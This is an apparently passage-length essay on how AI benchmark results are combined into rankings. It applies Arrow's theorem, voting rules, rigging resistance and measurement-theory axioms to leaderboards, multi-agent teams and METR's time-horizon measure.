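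In *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (2024), the economist Eric Maskin also attributes the impossibility to the independence condition, which he calls unjustifiably strong. He replaces it with a weaker condition that lets the order of two candidates also depend on how many others each voter places between them. The impossibility then disappears, and Maskin defends the rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. For a benchmark, the weaker condition means measuring the gap between two models by the number of models ranked between them, which depends on which models developers happen to have released.

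### What a new model can change

Under the *Borda count*, a model earns one point on each task for every model it beats there. If no task has ties, this gives the same ranking as mean win rate. Zhang and Hardt show how a new model can change the result, using an example with nine tasks:

| Tasks | Before D enters | After D enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5 to 7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
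| 8 and 9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D enters, A and B tie with 10 points each, and C has 7. Afterwards B has 19 points, A has 16, D has 10 and C has 9. The order of A, B and C on each task is unchanged, and A still beats B on six of the nine tasks, but B now leads. B gains the most points because it beats D on every task, while A beats D on only six. A developer could therefore raise a model's position by releasing a slightly worse version of it.

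*Beyond Arrow* finds such reversals in HELM's results for MMLU. For each of the 57 subjects, the paper ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average position on accuracy, running time and length of output, then added one more model. In 44 subjects, at least one pair of the original 15 changed order. In world history, the added model was a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. One reversal among the 105 pairs was enough to count a subject, so the result shows that reversals are easy to find, but not that they reorder whole rankings.

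Pairwise majority voting avoids this problem, because the vote between A and B involves no other model. It fails on the social ordering condition instead. The cycles that *Beyond Arrow* found in 51 of the 57 subjects come from majorities of metrics, as in this one from the test of formal logic:

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
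| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

A subject counted as having a cycle if any three of six metrics produced one among any three models. With 23 models and 20 ways to choose the metrics, each subject had up to 35,420 chances to produce a cycle, so finding cycles in 51 of 57 subjects is weak evidence of how often a particular comparison cycles. In a separate test of 198,702 combinations of subject, models and metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for random rankings. When one of the three metrics measured accuracy and the other two measured time and length, the figure fell to 81 per cent.

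### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem shows that some combination of task rankings will cause problems, but not how serious those problems are in existing benchmarks. Zhang and Hardt measured this on seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. Their diversity measure runs from 0, when every task ranks the models identically, to 1, when the rankings have nothing in common. Their sensitivity measure is the largest change they could cause in the overall ranking by making an irrelevant change.

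For ordinal benchmarks, the irrelevant change was adding models. Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models on their own, then searched for the subset of the other models whose addition changed this ranking most. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one model moved by at least half the maximum possible distance. But seven of the eleven benchmarks test image generators and cover only 26 models. The top fifth on those seven is about five models, so half the maximum distance is two places.

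For cardinal benchmarks, the search could replace up to 99 per cent of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks all the gaps between models' scores on that task in the same proportion, so their order on the task stays the same. More than half of all pairs of models changed order in the combined ranking on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82. On GLUE, an older set of language tests with a diversity of 0.16, only 11 per cent did. When the search had to leave at least half the answers on each task unchanged, the figure for the OpenLLM Leaderboard fell to 13 per cent.

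More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive in both groups. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order was 0.96 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones. Zhang and Hardt suggest that the ordinal correlation may be lower because they had to estimate missing scores for some models on some ordinal benchmarks.

Part of the relationship is arithmetic, because reweighting the tasks can reverse the order of two models only if the tasks rank them differently. The sensitivity figures also describe the worst change a deliberate search could find. Ordinary changes can have much smaller effects. For example, dropping one benchmark from a composite left most pairs of models in the same order.

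### Scores with unrelated units

Adding a new model can't reverse the order of A's and B's average scores if their own scores stay the same. Averaging therefore seems to escape Arrow's theorem, but an average depends on more than the order of the models on each task, so the scores have to carry that extra information. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework from rankings to numerical scores, which makes it possible to check how much information is enough.

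Sen's approach requires the overall ranking to stay the same under every permissible change to the scores. If each task's scores form an interval scale, and an evaluator may choose the unit and zero on each task separately, then changing the unit or zero on any one task must not change the ranking. In this approach, independence means that the order of A and B may depend only on their scores.

Arrow's impossibility theorem also applies when scores are on interval scales. If A scores 80 and B scores 90 on a task, a permissible change can turn these scores into 0 and 1, or into any other two numbers in the same order. When a rule considers only two models, the only usable information on each task is therefore which model did better, as with rankings. Interval scales carry information about the relative size of gaps, but using it would mean comparing the gap between A and B with a gap that involves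 a third model, and the independence condition forbids that.

Some benchmarks score each model relative to the others. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes how AgentBench, a set of tests for language models acting as agents, divides each task's scores by the average score on that task. This removes the unit but makes the result depend on which other models were tested. Suppose A scores 80 and 50 on two tasks and B scores 90 and 45. Dividing by the two models' average on each task and adding the results puts B ahead, 2.01 to 1.99. If a third model scores 100 and 5, the averages change, and A leads 2.39 to 2.35.

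If the scores share more structure, some rules survive. The same two models show which:

| Change to the second task | A's scores | B's scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80, 50 | 90, 45 | B leads, 67.5 to 65.0 | B leads, 63.6 to 63.2 |
| Unit tripled | 80, 150 | 90, 135 | A leads, 115.0 to 112.5 | B leads, 110.2 to 109.5 |
| 25 subtracted | 80, 25 | 90, 20 | B leads, 55.0 to 52.5 | A leads, 44.7 to 42.4 |

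The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. Tripling both models' scores on the second task multiplies both geometric means by √3, so the leader stays the same, whatever the unit. But it moves the lead on the arithmetic mean from B to A, because A's 5-point lead on the second task grows to 15 while B's 10-point lead on the first stays the same. Spoiling two thirds of the answers on the first task, as in Zhang and Hardt's experiment, would also put A ahead on the arithmetic mean, because B's lead on that task would shrink to about 3.3.

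The geometric mean is also the only kind of rule that always has this property, apart from a choice of weights. According to a theorem in *Determining merged relative scores*, a continuous rule for positive scores keeps its order under every separate change of units only if it ranks models by a product of the form

p₁^c₁ × p₂^c₂ × … × pₙ^cₙ,

where p₁ to pₙ are a model's scores and c₁ to cₙ are fixed weights, or by a strictly monotonic function of that product. Aczél and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, studied many combinations of scale types and conditions. The arithmetic mean was often the only function that qualified, and the geometric mean was the only one in even more cases.

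The last row of the table shows the limit of the result. If the second task has four options per question, blind guessing scores 25 per cent, and an evaluator might subtract 25 points so that zero means no better than guessing. The geometric mean then puts A ahead, although the arithmetic mean still favours B, because subtracting the same amount from both models doesn't change the difference between them. Each kind of mean is safe against one kind of change:

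| What may vary separately on each task | Rules that keep their order |
|---|---|
| Unit and zero | only rules that break one of Arrow's other conditions |
| Unit only | weighted geometric means |
| Zero only | weighted arithmetic means |

The geometric mean therefore suits quantities with a natural zero, such as running time, cost or money earned. Its use for accuracy is harder to defend. A model that solves none of the items on a hard mathematics test may still know a good deal of mathematics, so a score of zero doesn't mark an absence of ability. The geometric mean would put that model last, however well it did on other tests. It would also treat an improvement from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent as equal to one from 45 to 90.

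Neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean determines how to weight the tasks. If the second task counts twice, A leads under the geometric mean, with 80 × 50² = 200,000 against 90 × 45² = 182,250, whatever units the scores are in. The average score is *meaningful*, in the sense of measurement theory, only if a point on one task is equivalent to a fixed number of points on each of the others. Two percentages have the same range, but this doesn't show that a point on one is equivalent to a point on the other.

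### Rankings that fit a pattern

Arrow's theorem also requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's reason was that someone has to choose the rule before knowing people's preferences, and the less anyone knows in advance, the more combinations the rule must handle. *Beyond Arrow* objects that evaluators know a good deal in advance, because metrics are related in systematic ways. For example, larger models tend to be more accurate but slower. If some combinations never occur, a rule doesn't have to handle them.

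The economist Duncan Black described the best-known restriction of this kind in 1948. Rankings are *single-peaked* if the models can be arranged along one line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of metrics, majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking. The winner is the model ranked highest by the median metric, when the metrics are ordered by the positions of their highest-ranked models on the line.

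When rankings are single-peaked, the models can be arranged in a line so that, of any three, the middle one is never ranked last. In the formal logic example, GPT-3.5 is last on accuracy, GPT-4 on time and Qwen1.5 on length, so no such arrangement exists. One does exist for GPT-3.5 and the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 on MMLU's questions about human ageing. The November version was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the June version gave the shortest answers. The June version was never last, so the rankings are single-peaked with it in the middle, and it beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

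*Beyond Arrow* tested for this pattern in 3,486 settings, each a set of three to nine models combined with three to six metrics. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 settings, or 41 per cent. Two other patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking under certain conditions were less common. In 1,208 settings, the models fell on all subjects into blocks that every metric ranked together, entirely above or entirely below the rest. In 461 settings, any two metrics disagreed on the order of at most one pair of models.

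When all the metrics were versions of accuracy, which differ only in how strictly they match the model's answer to the correct one, the rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 411 of 415 settings. When the metrics included time or length, this was true in 1,015 of 3,071 settings. Single-peakedness is less useful in the accuracy-only settings, because those metrics hardly disagree and any sensible rule would give much the same ranking.

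The number of models matters too:

| Models compared on three metrics | Single-peaked on HELM MMLU | Single-peaked if rankings were random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 22.6% | 0.004% |

These figures count each subject separately. HELM's rankings have far more structure than chance would give, which supports the objection to Arrow's condition. But public leaderboards often list dozens of models, and the pattern already fails for most subjects when nine models are compared.

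Single-peaked rankings were rarer still in two older benchmark suites for classifiers. They occurred on 7 of 63 data sets in PMLB and on none of 80 in OpenML, which compares accuracy with two kinds of running time. A consistent ranking can still exist without single-peakedness, which is a sufficient but not necessary condition. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking on 40 of the OpenML data sets, and on another 21 one classifier beat every other. For the remaining 19, *Beyond Arrow* recommends reporting the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. This group was smaller than the full list on 18 of them.

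Even where majority voting works on every subject, the evaluator still has to combine 57 rankings into one. *Beyond Arrow* uses a kind of median, the ranking that best represents the whole set. The subjects are the voters in this second step, so Arrow's theorem applies again unless the subjects' rankings also fit a pattern. A pattern among the metrics within each subject doesn't guarantee that they will.

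A designer who adopts majority voting because today's models fit the pattern can't be sure that later models will. The objection to unrestricted domain is therefore stronger for a fixed comparison, such as a company choosing among five models, than for a leaderboard that stays open to new entries.

### Voting rules in use

Evaluators who accept that every rule fails somewhere can choose the failure they mind least. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, offer eight voting rules for benchmarks and applied several to GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. To test independence, they started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often a newcomer changed the order of the first two. They repeated this 50 times. The table gives the average counts:

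| Rule | What it ranks by | GLUE (30 systems) | SuperGLUE (22 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | average score | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | majority wins minus majority defeats | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimax | size of the worst majority defeat | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Plurality | number of first places | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda | number of systems beaten, over all tasks | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on | 9.1 | 4.2 |

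Plurality and minimax look more stable than they are because they often leave systems tied. Plurality left 25 systems tied on GLUE. Every rule agreed on the best system on GLUE, but on SuperGLUE three of the five voting rules chose a different leader from the system with the highest average score. The human baseline on GLUE ranked up to 13 places higher under the voting rules than by average score, because people were the best at several tasks.

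Lanctot and colleagues compare voting rules by three properties. A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it always picks a model that beats every other by majority, when there is one. It is *clone-consistent* if adding near-copies of a model doesn't change the result, so developers would not be able to game the ranking by releasing a slightly worse version of a model. It is *population-consistent* if, whenever it picks the same winner on two separate sets of tasks, it also picks that winner on the combined set. No rule that always returns a definite winner can be both Condorcet-consistent and population-consistent.

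Their preferred method, *maximal lotteries*, has all three properties because it returns probabilities instead of a definite winner. It treats the majority margins as the payoffs of a game in which two players each pick a model, and finds the mixture of picks that never loses on average. If one model beats every other, it gets probability 1. In the formal logic cycle, where each model beats one rival by two metrics to one, all three get 1/3. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the probabilities because they are not a ranking. To get a ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat the procedure on the remaining models. The theorem applies to the resulting order, which must therefore violate independence for some combinations of votes.

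In practice, the rules often rank the same system first. Lanctot and colleagues applied nine of them to eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games. The programs finished in a different order on every game, but all nine rules put Rainbow first. On AgentBench, GPT-4 beat each of the other 24 models on a majority of tasks, so it was also first under every rule they tried. The choice of rule matters most when there is no such winner or when people care about the lower places.

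### How many tasks a developer must rig

A rule also determines how much a developer can gain by cheating. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, compare putting a benchmark's tasks into a model's training data to bribing voters. They assume that training on a task gives the model a perfect score there and leaves its other scores unchanged. For each model in turn, they calculate the smallest number of tasks that would bring it to the top. The table gives the median over all models:

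| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is much harder to rig than the arithmetic mean. Suppose the leader scores 70 on each of 24 tasks and a weaker model scores 50, so the weaker model trails by 480 points in total. Under the arithmetic mean, each rigged task adds 50 points to the weaker model's total, so rigging ten tasks is enough. Under mean win rate, suppose the leader beats 95 per cent of models on every task and the weaker model beats half. Each rigged task then puts the weaker model only 5 percentage points ahead of the leader, while each unrigged task leaves it 45 behind, so 22 tasks must be rigged. Under pairwise majority, coming first on half the tasks is always enough, because no rival can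 then beat the model on more than half.

Assuming that a rigged task yields a perfect score makes cheating look easier than it may be, because leaked questions may raise scores only partly and training on them can lower scores on other tasks. The medians describe typical models, and a model already near the top needs to rig fewer tasks. On MMLU, 14 per cent of the models could take first place by rigging at most five subjects when the ranking uses the arithmetic mean, and 5 per cent could when it uses mean win rate.

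HELM adopted mean win rate because its tests used metrics on different scales. In 2025 HELM Capabilities, a newer leaderboard from the same project, switched to mean scores, partly because win rates depend on which other models are on the list. With mean scores, adding a model doesn't change the order of the others, but developers can more easily rig the ranking by training on a few tasks. Averaging also requires scores that share a unit. The study of rigging covers only one kind of manipulation, and it leaves out how a developer could exploit mean win rate by submitting extra models.

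### Representing groups of users

Every rule so far is meant to produce a ranking that reflects the electorate as a whole. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that such a ranking can fail a large minority, and that head-to-head results may not reveal this. They describe two groups of users choosing among six models, a to f. In the first group, 60 per cent rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40 per cent rank them in reverse order. The second group has ten different rankings, each held by 10 per cent. In both groups, every model beats every model later in the alphabet by 60 to 40, so Bradley–Terry ratings rank them from a to f.

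Suppose a user tries only the three top-ranked models. Everyone in the second group finds their favourite among a, b and c, but 40 per cent of users in the first group find only their three least favourite models.

Haghtalab and colleagues want leaderboards to be *locally stable*. The top k models are locally stable if, for each model outside them, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k. For the top three, the limit is a third of users. In the first group, 40 per cent prefer f to all of a, b and c, so the ranking fails this condition. Putting f third, ahead of c, fixes this.

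Their algorithm builds rankings that approximately meet this standard at every cut-off, but it needs several comparisons from each user, and the number grows with k. One vote per person isn't enough, since the two groups would look the same. When choosing a single set of top models, the proof allows a group of dissatisfied users up to about 16 times the ideal limit. This is a weak guarantee for short lists, because 16/k is at least the whole population unless k is above 16. In experiments based partly on Arena's votes, with some user preferences simulated, the method did much better than this guarantee, and ordinary Bradley–Terry rankings sometimes violated stability.

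A locally stable ranking also means something different from an ordinary one. A model's position shows that a large enough group of users would object if it were lower, but two neighbouring positions don't show which model most users would choose. In the first group, for example, f now ranks above c, although 60 per cent of users prefer c to f.

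## Whether capability can be added up the way length can

Votes and ranks show only order, so no voting rule can show that one model is twice as capable as another. Such statements make sense for length because people can lay rods end to end. For them to make sense for capability, there would have to be a way to combine two AI models into a third whose capability is the sum of theirs.

### The axioms for adding

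A set of objects is an *extensive structure* if people can compare and join the objects in a way that satisfies six axioms. In the table, a ≻ b means a is longer than b, and a ~ b means they are equally long.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak order | any two objects are comparable, and a ≿ b and b ≿ c imply a ≿ c |
| Associativity | (a ∘ b) ∘ c ~ a ∘ (b ∘ c) |
| Monotonicity | a ≿ b if and only if a ∘ c ≿ b ∘ c |
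| Positivity | a ∘ b ≻ a and a ∘ b ≻ b |
| Archimedean condition | however short a is and however long b is, enough copies of a joined together exceed b |
| Solvability | if a ≻ b, some object c is small enough that a ≻ b ∘ c |

Hölder proved in 1901 that axioms much like these guarantee an additive representation in positive numbers, which is a ratio scale like the one for the length of rods.

The proof compares rod x with a shorter rod u by counting copies of each. Copies of u laid end to end form a *standard sequence*, like the centimetre marks on a ruler. If three copies of x reach past seven copies of u but not past eight, x is between 2.33 and 2.67 times as long as u. If thirty copies of x reach past 73 copies of u but not past 74, the range narrows to between 2.43 and 2.47. The Archimedean condition ensures that enough copies of u always match or exceed the length of x, and the other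 axioms ensure that different counts don't contradict each other.

Narens and Luce distinguish solvability from the other five axioms, which must hold wherever an additive representation exists. Positivity, for example, must hold because adding a positive number to φ(a) always gives more than φ(a). One clear violation of any of these five therefore rules out an additive representation for the operation being tested. Solvability only requires a rich enough supply of objects, so an additive representation may still exist when it fails.

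The operation that combines objects doesn't have to work for every pair. Rods have to be joined on a flat platform, so some pairs will be too long to fit, and probabilities add only for events that can't happen together.

### Pooling what two models can solve

The simplest way to join two models is to give both the same items and count an item as solved if either solves it, assuming that a checker always recognises a right answer. If A solves items 1 to 3 and B solves items 4 and 5, the pair solves five items, so the counts add. But a model pooled with a copy of itself solves only the same items, so A ∘ A ~ A. An additive representation would need φ(A) + φ(A) = φ(A), which holds only if φ(A) = 0. Pooling therefore fails positivity. It also fails the Archimedean condition, since no number of copies of A will solve as many items as a model that solves one more than A.

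Ranking by the number of items solved also violates monotonicity. Suppose A and C solve the same three items and B solves two others. A ranks above B, but A pooled with C solves only three items, while B pooled with C solves five.

An evaluator could copy the rule for probabilities and pool only models with no solved items in common. But any two models that each solve more than half of a benchmark share at least one item, so the rule would exclude most pairs that buyers want to compare.

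### Majority votes and teams of agents

Three models can combine their answers without a checker by majority vote, where the team gives the answer that at least two of them chose. When each question has two options and the models' errors are independent, three models that are each right 70 per cent of the time produce a vote that is right 78.4 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). But if one model is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent, the vote is right only 79.2 per cent of the time. The team does worse than its best member, which violates positivity.

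The accuracy of models combined by majority vote also depends on how they are grouped. If nine models, each independently right 70 per cent of the time, vote together, the majority is right 90.1 per cent of the time. If they vote in three groups of three and the groups then vote, the figure is 88.0 per cent. Rods joined end to end have the same total length however they are grouped, as associativity requires.

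Errors that models share reduce the gain further. If each of the three models is still right 70 per cent of the time, but all three get the same fifth of the questions wrong, each is right on 87.5 per cent of the rest, and the vote is right 76.6 per cent of the time overall. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above 80 per cent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviews research in which the gains from extra agents level off or reverse, and lists redundant outputs, limited diversity and coordination overhead as explanations.

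Agents can also divide the work instead of voting on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that require many steps, such as web browsing and software repair. Across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, they gave each team the same total budget of steps as a single agent. Teams helped most on Finance Agent, a set of financial analysis tasks, and hurt most on PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks in the video game Minecraft:

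| Structure | Finance Agent | PlanCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.349 | 0.568 |
| Agents work separately, and a program strings their outputs together | about 0.55 | 0.170 |
| A coordinator directs the others | 0.631 | 0.282 |
| Agents debate with one another | 0.609 | 0.332 |
| A coordinator plus some discussion | 0.604 | 0.346 |

Every kind of team scored below the single agent on PlanCraft, so positivity fails there. Kim and colleagues traced the losses to unnecessary division of labour. To make a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. The coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, and only the crafting was necessary.

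On Finance Agent, all four team structures improved on the single agent, but by different amounts, so "these agents working together" doesn't name a single operation that could serve as addition. Across the benchmarks, extra agents also tended to lower scores once a single agent succeeded on more than 45 per cent of tasks. A team structure can therefore help a weak agent and hinder a strong one, whereas joining one rod to another always gives a greater length.

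The fixed budget makes these teams an imperfect counterpart of joined rods. Joined rods keep their full length, but each agent in a team had fewer steps than the agent working alone. The teams might have lost less on PlanCraft if each agent had been given the full number of steps. The results on the two programming benchmarks are less certain than the others because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so a single task changes its score by 5 points.

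### Longer tests

Counts of correct answers add when an evaluator combines two tests. A model that solves 30 of 40 items on one test and 45 of 60 on another solves 75 of 100 on the combined test. But combining the tests does not change the model. Adding a copy of the first test would raise the count by another 30 without making the model more capable.

Luce and Suppes describe a case in which counting does produce a measure. If any two objects in a set balance on a pair of scales, then two groups of them balance if and only if they contain the same number of objects. The number of objects therefore measures weight, and people can use the set to weigh other things. For a count of solved items to measure capability in this way, someone would first have to show that any two items are equivalent, as any two of the objects are. Benchmarks mix easy and hard items, and nobody has a counterpart to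 the scales for comparing them.

### Repeated attempts and chained steps

Addition does appear in two calculations with success probabilities. In the first, an agent has several attempts at one task, and a perfect checker recognises a success. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)². Logarithms turn products into sums, so −ln(1 − p) adds:

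| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | −ln(1 − p) for that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 2.08 |

This also works for two different models. If A succeeds half the time and B independently succeeds a fifth of the time, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and their values of −ln(1 − p) sum to the combined value, 0.69 + 0.22 ≈ 0.92. The operation is a genuine concatenation and satisfies all five necessary axioms, as long as no probability is 0 or 1.

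It does so only for one task at a time. On the task above, one attempt by A is worth about 3.1 attempts by B, since 0.693 divided by 0.223 is 3.1. On a task where A succeeds 10 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, one attempt by A is worth about a fifth of an attempt by B. The numbers therefore measure how many attempts a task has had, in units of one chosen model's attempts, but they give no ratio between the two models that holds across tasks.

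The addition fails when scores are averaged over tasks. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 50 per cent, and a second attempt at each task leaves the score at 50 per cent instead of raising it to 75. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found something close to this in repeated runs of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks, conducted by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83 per cent.

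This shows that a model's average success rate is a poor guide to how much another attempt will raise the chance of success. If two runs with a success rate of 50 per cent agreed 83 per cent of the time, a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success to only 58.5 per cent. The agreement doesn't show that one run influences the next, because some tasks are harder for a model than others of the same length.

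The checker's errors also limit the success rate. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and the agent is right half the time. The first answer the checker accepts is then right 91 per cent of the time, and more attempts cannot raise the success rate above that.

In the second calculation, a task consists of steps that must all succeed. If an agent completes each of two steps with probability 0.9 and the steps are independent, it completes both with probability 0.81. Here −ln p adds, since it is 0.105 for each step and 0.21 for both. The total grows with each step, so it measures how long the task is for that agent. An agent has an even chance of finishing a chain of 69 steps if it completes each step 99 per cent of the time, and a chain of 138 if it completes each step 99.5 per cent of the time.

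This sum also fails when the outcomes of the steps depend on each other. An agent that gets the first step right may have understood the task and so be more likely to get the second right too. If it then succeeds at the second step 98 per cent of the time, it completes both with probability 0.88. The sum also fails for agents that notice and repair their earlier mistakes, because a failed step no longer means that the whole task fails.

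The two calculations assign different numbers to the same probability because the first measures the number of attempts and the second measures the length of a chain. A success rate of 0.75, for example, gets 1.39 in the first and 0.29 in the second.

### METR's time horizon

METR expresses capability in hours, and hours can be added. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the *50 per cent time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For the 29 per cent of its 228 tasks that had no valid times, it used an expert's estimate. It runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per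 cent, which was about 4 minutes for GPT-4.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

A person who does a three-hour task and then a five-hour task works for eight hours, so the durations of tasks can be added. Doing tasks in sequence doesn't combine a model that has a three-hour horizon with one that has a five-hour horizon into a model that has an eight-hour horizon. The hours do put the models in order, but if that order is the only evidence, any increasing function of the hours would represent the models equally well.

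How fast capability is growing depends on the function that relates it to the time horizon. If capability were proportional to the horizon, it would double every 3.6 months. If it were proportional to the square root of the horizon, it would double every 7.2 months. If it grew with the logarithm, it would rise by the same amount every 3.6 months and would have no constant doubling time. All three functions put the models in the same order. "The time horizon doubles every 3.6 months" is therefore a meaningful statement about task lengths, but "capability doubles every 3.6 months" needs evidence that capability is proportional to the horizon.

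The trend in hours is more reliable than the individual horizons. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor, like changing the unit, leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler warns that the doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

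METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, so a tenfold increase in length always adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve, the same for every AI model, and predicting results on held-out tasks. The curve did better than the line on all 12 measures of accuracy they used, mostly because of improvements for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

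Their unit of difficulty comes from a form of the Rasch model, so the comparison depends on whether that model's units are equal. Outside the flat region, the curve is close to a straight line, which supports METR's assumption over much of its range. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the line to continue for tasks longer than the current ones, which take people up to 30 hours.

Long tasks also don't behave like chains of short ones, because a model's difficulties don't add along a chain the way hours do. If a 54-hour task were two independent 27-hour tasks in a row, a model with a 50 per cent time horizon of 27 hours would finish it 25 per cent of the time. It would finish a 108-hour task, a chain of four, 6.25 per cent of the time. On METR's curve, the log-odds of success instead fall by a fixed amount each time the length doubles. If the success rate falls to 25 per cent at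 54 hours, the curve gives 10 per cent at 108 hours.

METR doesn't claim that its time horizons measure capability on a scale that adds up the way length does. One of the measure's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) on its limits that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work. The author adds that the horizon isn't the time a model can work on its own, since models usually finish much faster than people. The note gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

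### Temperature, density and the Ferguson Committee

Many quantities in physics don't add either. Two litres of water have the same density as one litre, so density fails positivity just as pooling a model with its own copy does. Mixing equal amounts of a gas at 20 degrees and at 60 degrees gives a gas at 40 degrees, not 80. Physicists still measure density and temperature, so the lack of a concatenation doesn't by itself show that capability can't be measured.

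Density is an example of what Campbell called *derived measurement*. Mass and volume both add. For a given substance at a fixed temperature and pressure, mass divided by volume is the same for a drop as for a bucketful, and density is that constant. Density is a ratio scale because mass and volume are ratio scales and a law connects them.

The time horizon resembles a derived measure. Human working time can be added, and the horizon is a constant in a proposed law that connects working time with a model's chance of success. The law would have to hold for other samples of tasks, as the density of water does for other samples of water. According to METR's note, horizons are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success,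 although price should be a reasonable proxy for the hours of work. A model's horizon may therefore be constant across tasks like METR's but not across other kinds of tasks.

Temperature became measurable in another way. In 1959 Johann Pfanzagl published axioms for operations that average instead of adding. The most important, *bisymmetry*, requires (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d) ~ (a ∘ c) ∘ (b ∘ d). If joining a thing with its equal also changes nothing (a ∘ a ~ a), then with some further conditions the number for a mixture is a weighted average of the numbers for its parts, and these numbers form an interval scale.

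Randomly routing requests between models is an operation of this kind. If a router sends half the requests to a model that scores 60 per cent and half to one that scores 80, its expected score is 70. That follows from the definition of a score, so it doesn't test the axioms. A buyer's choices could test them, as in the theory of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Suppose a buyer prefers model A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B and a router that sends 60 per cent of requests to A and the rest to C. Setting A at 1 and C at 0 puts B at 0.6. If the buyer's other choices were consistent with these numbers, the numbers would form an interval scale. But the scale would measure how much that buyer values each model for those requests, and another buyer's choices might give the same models different numbers.

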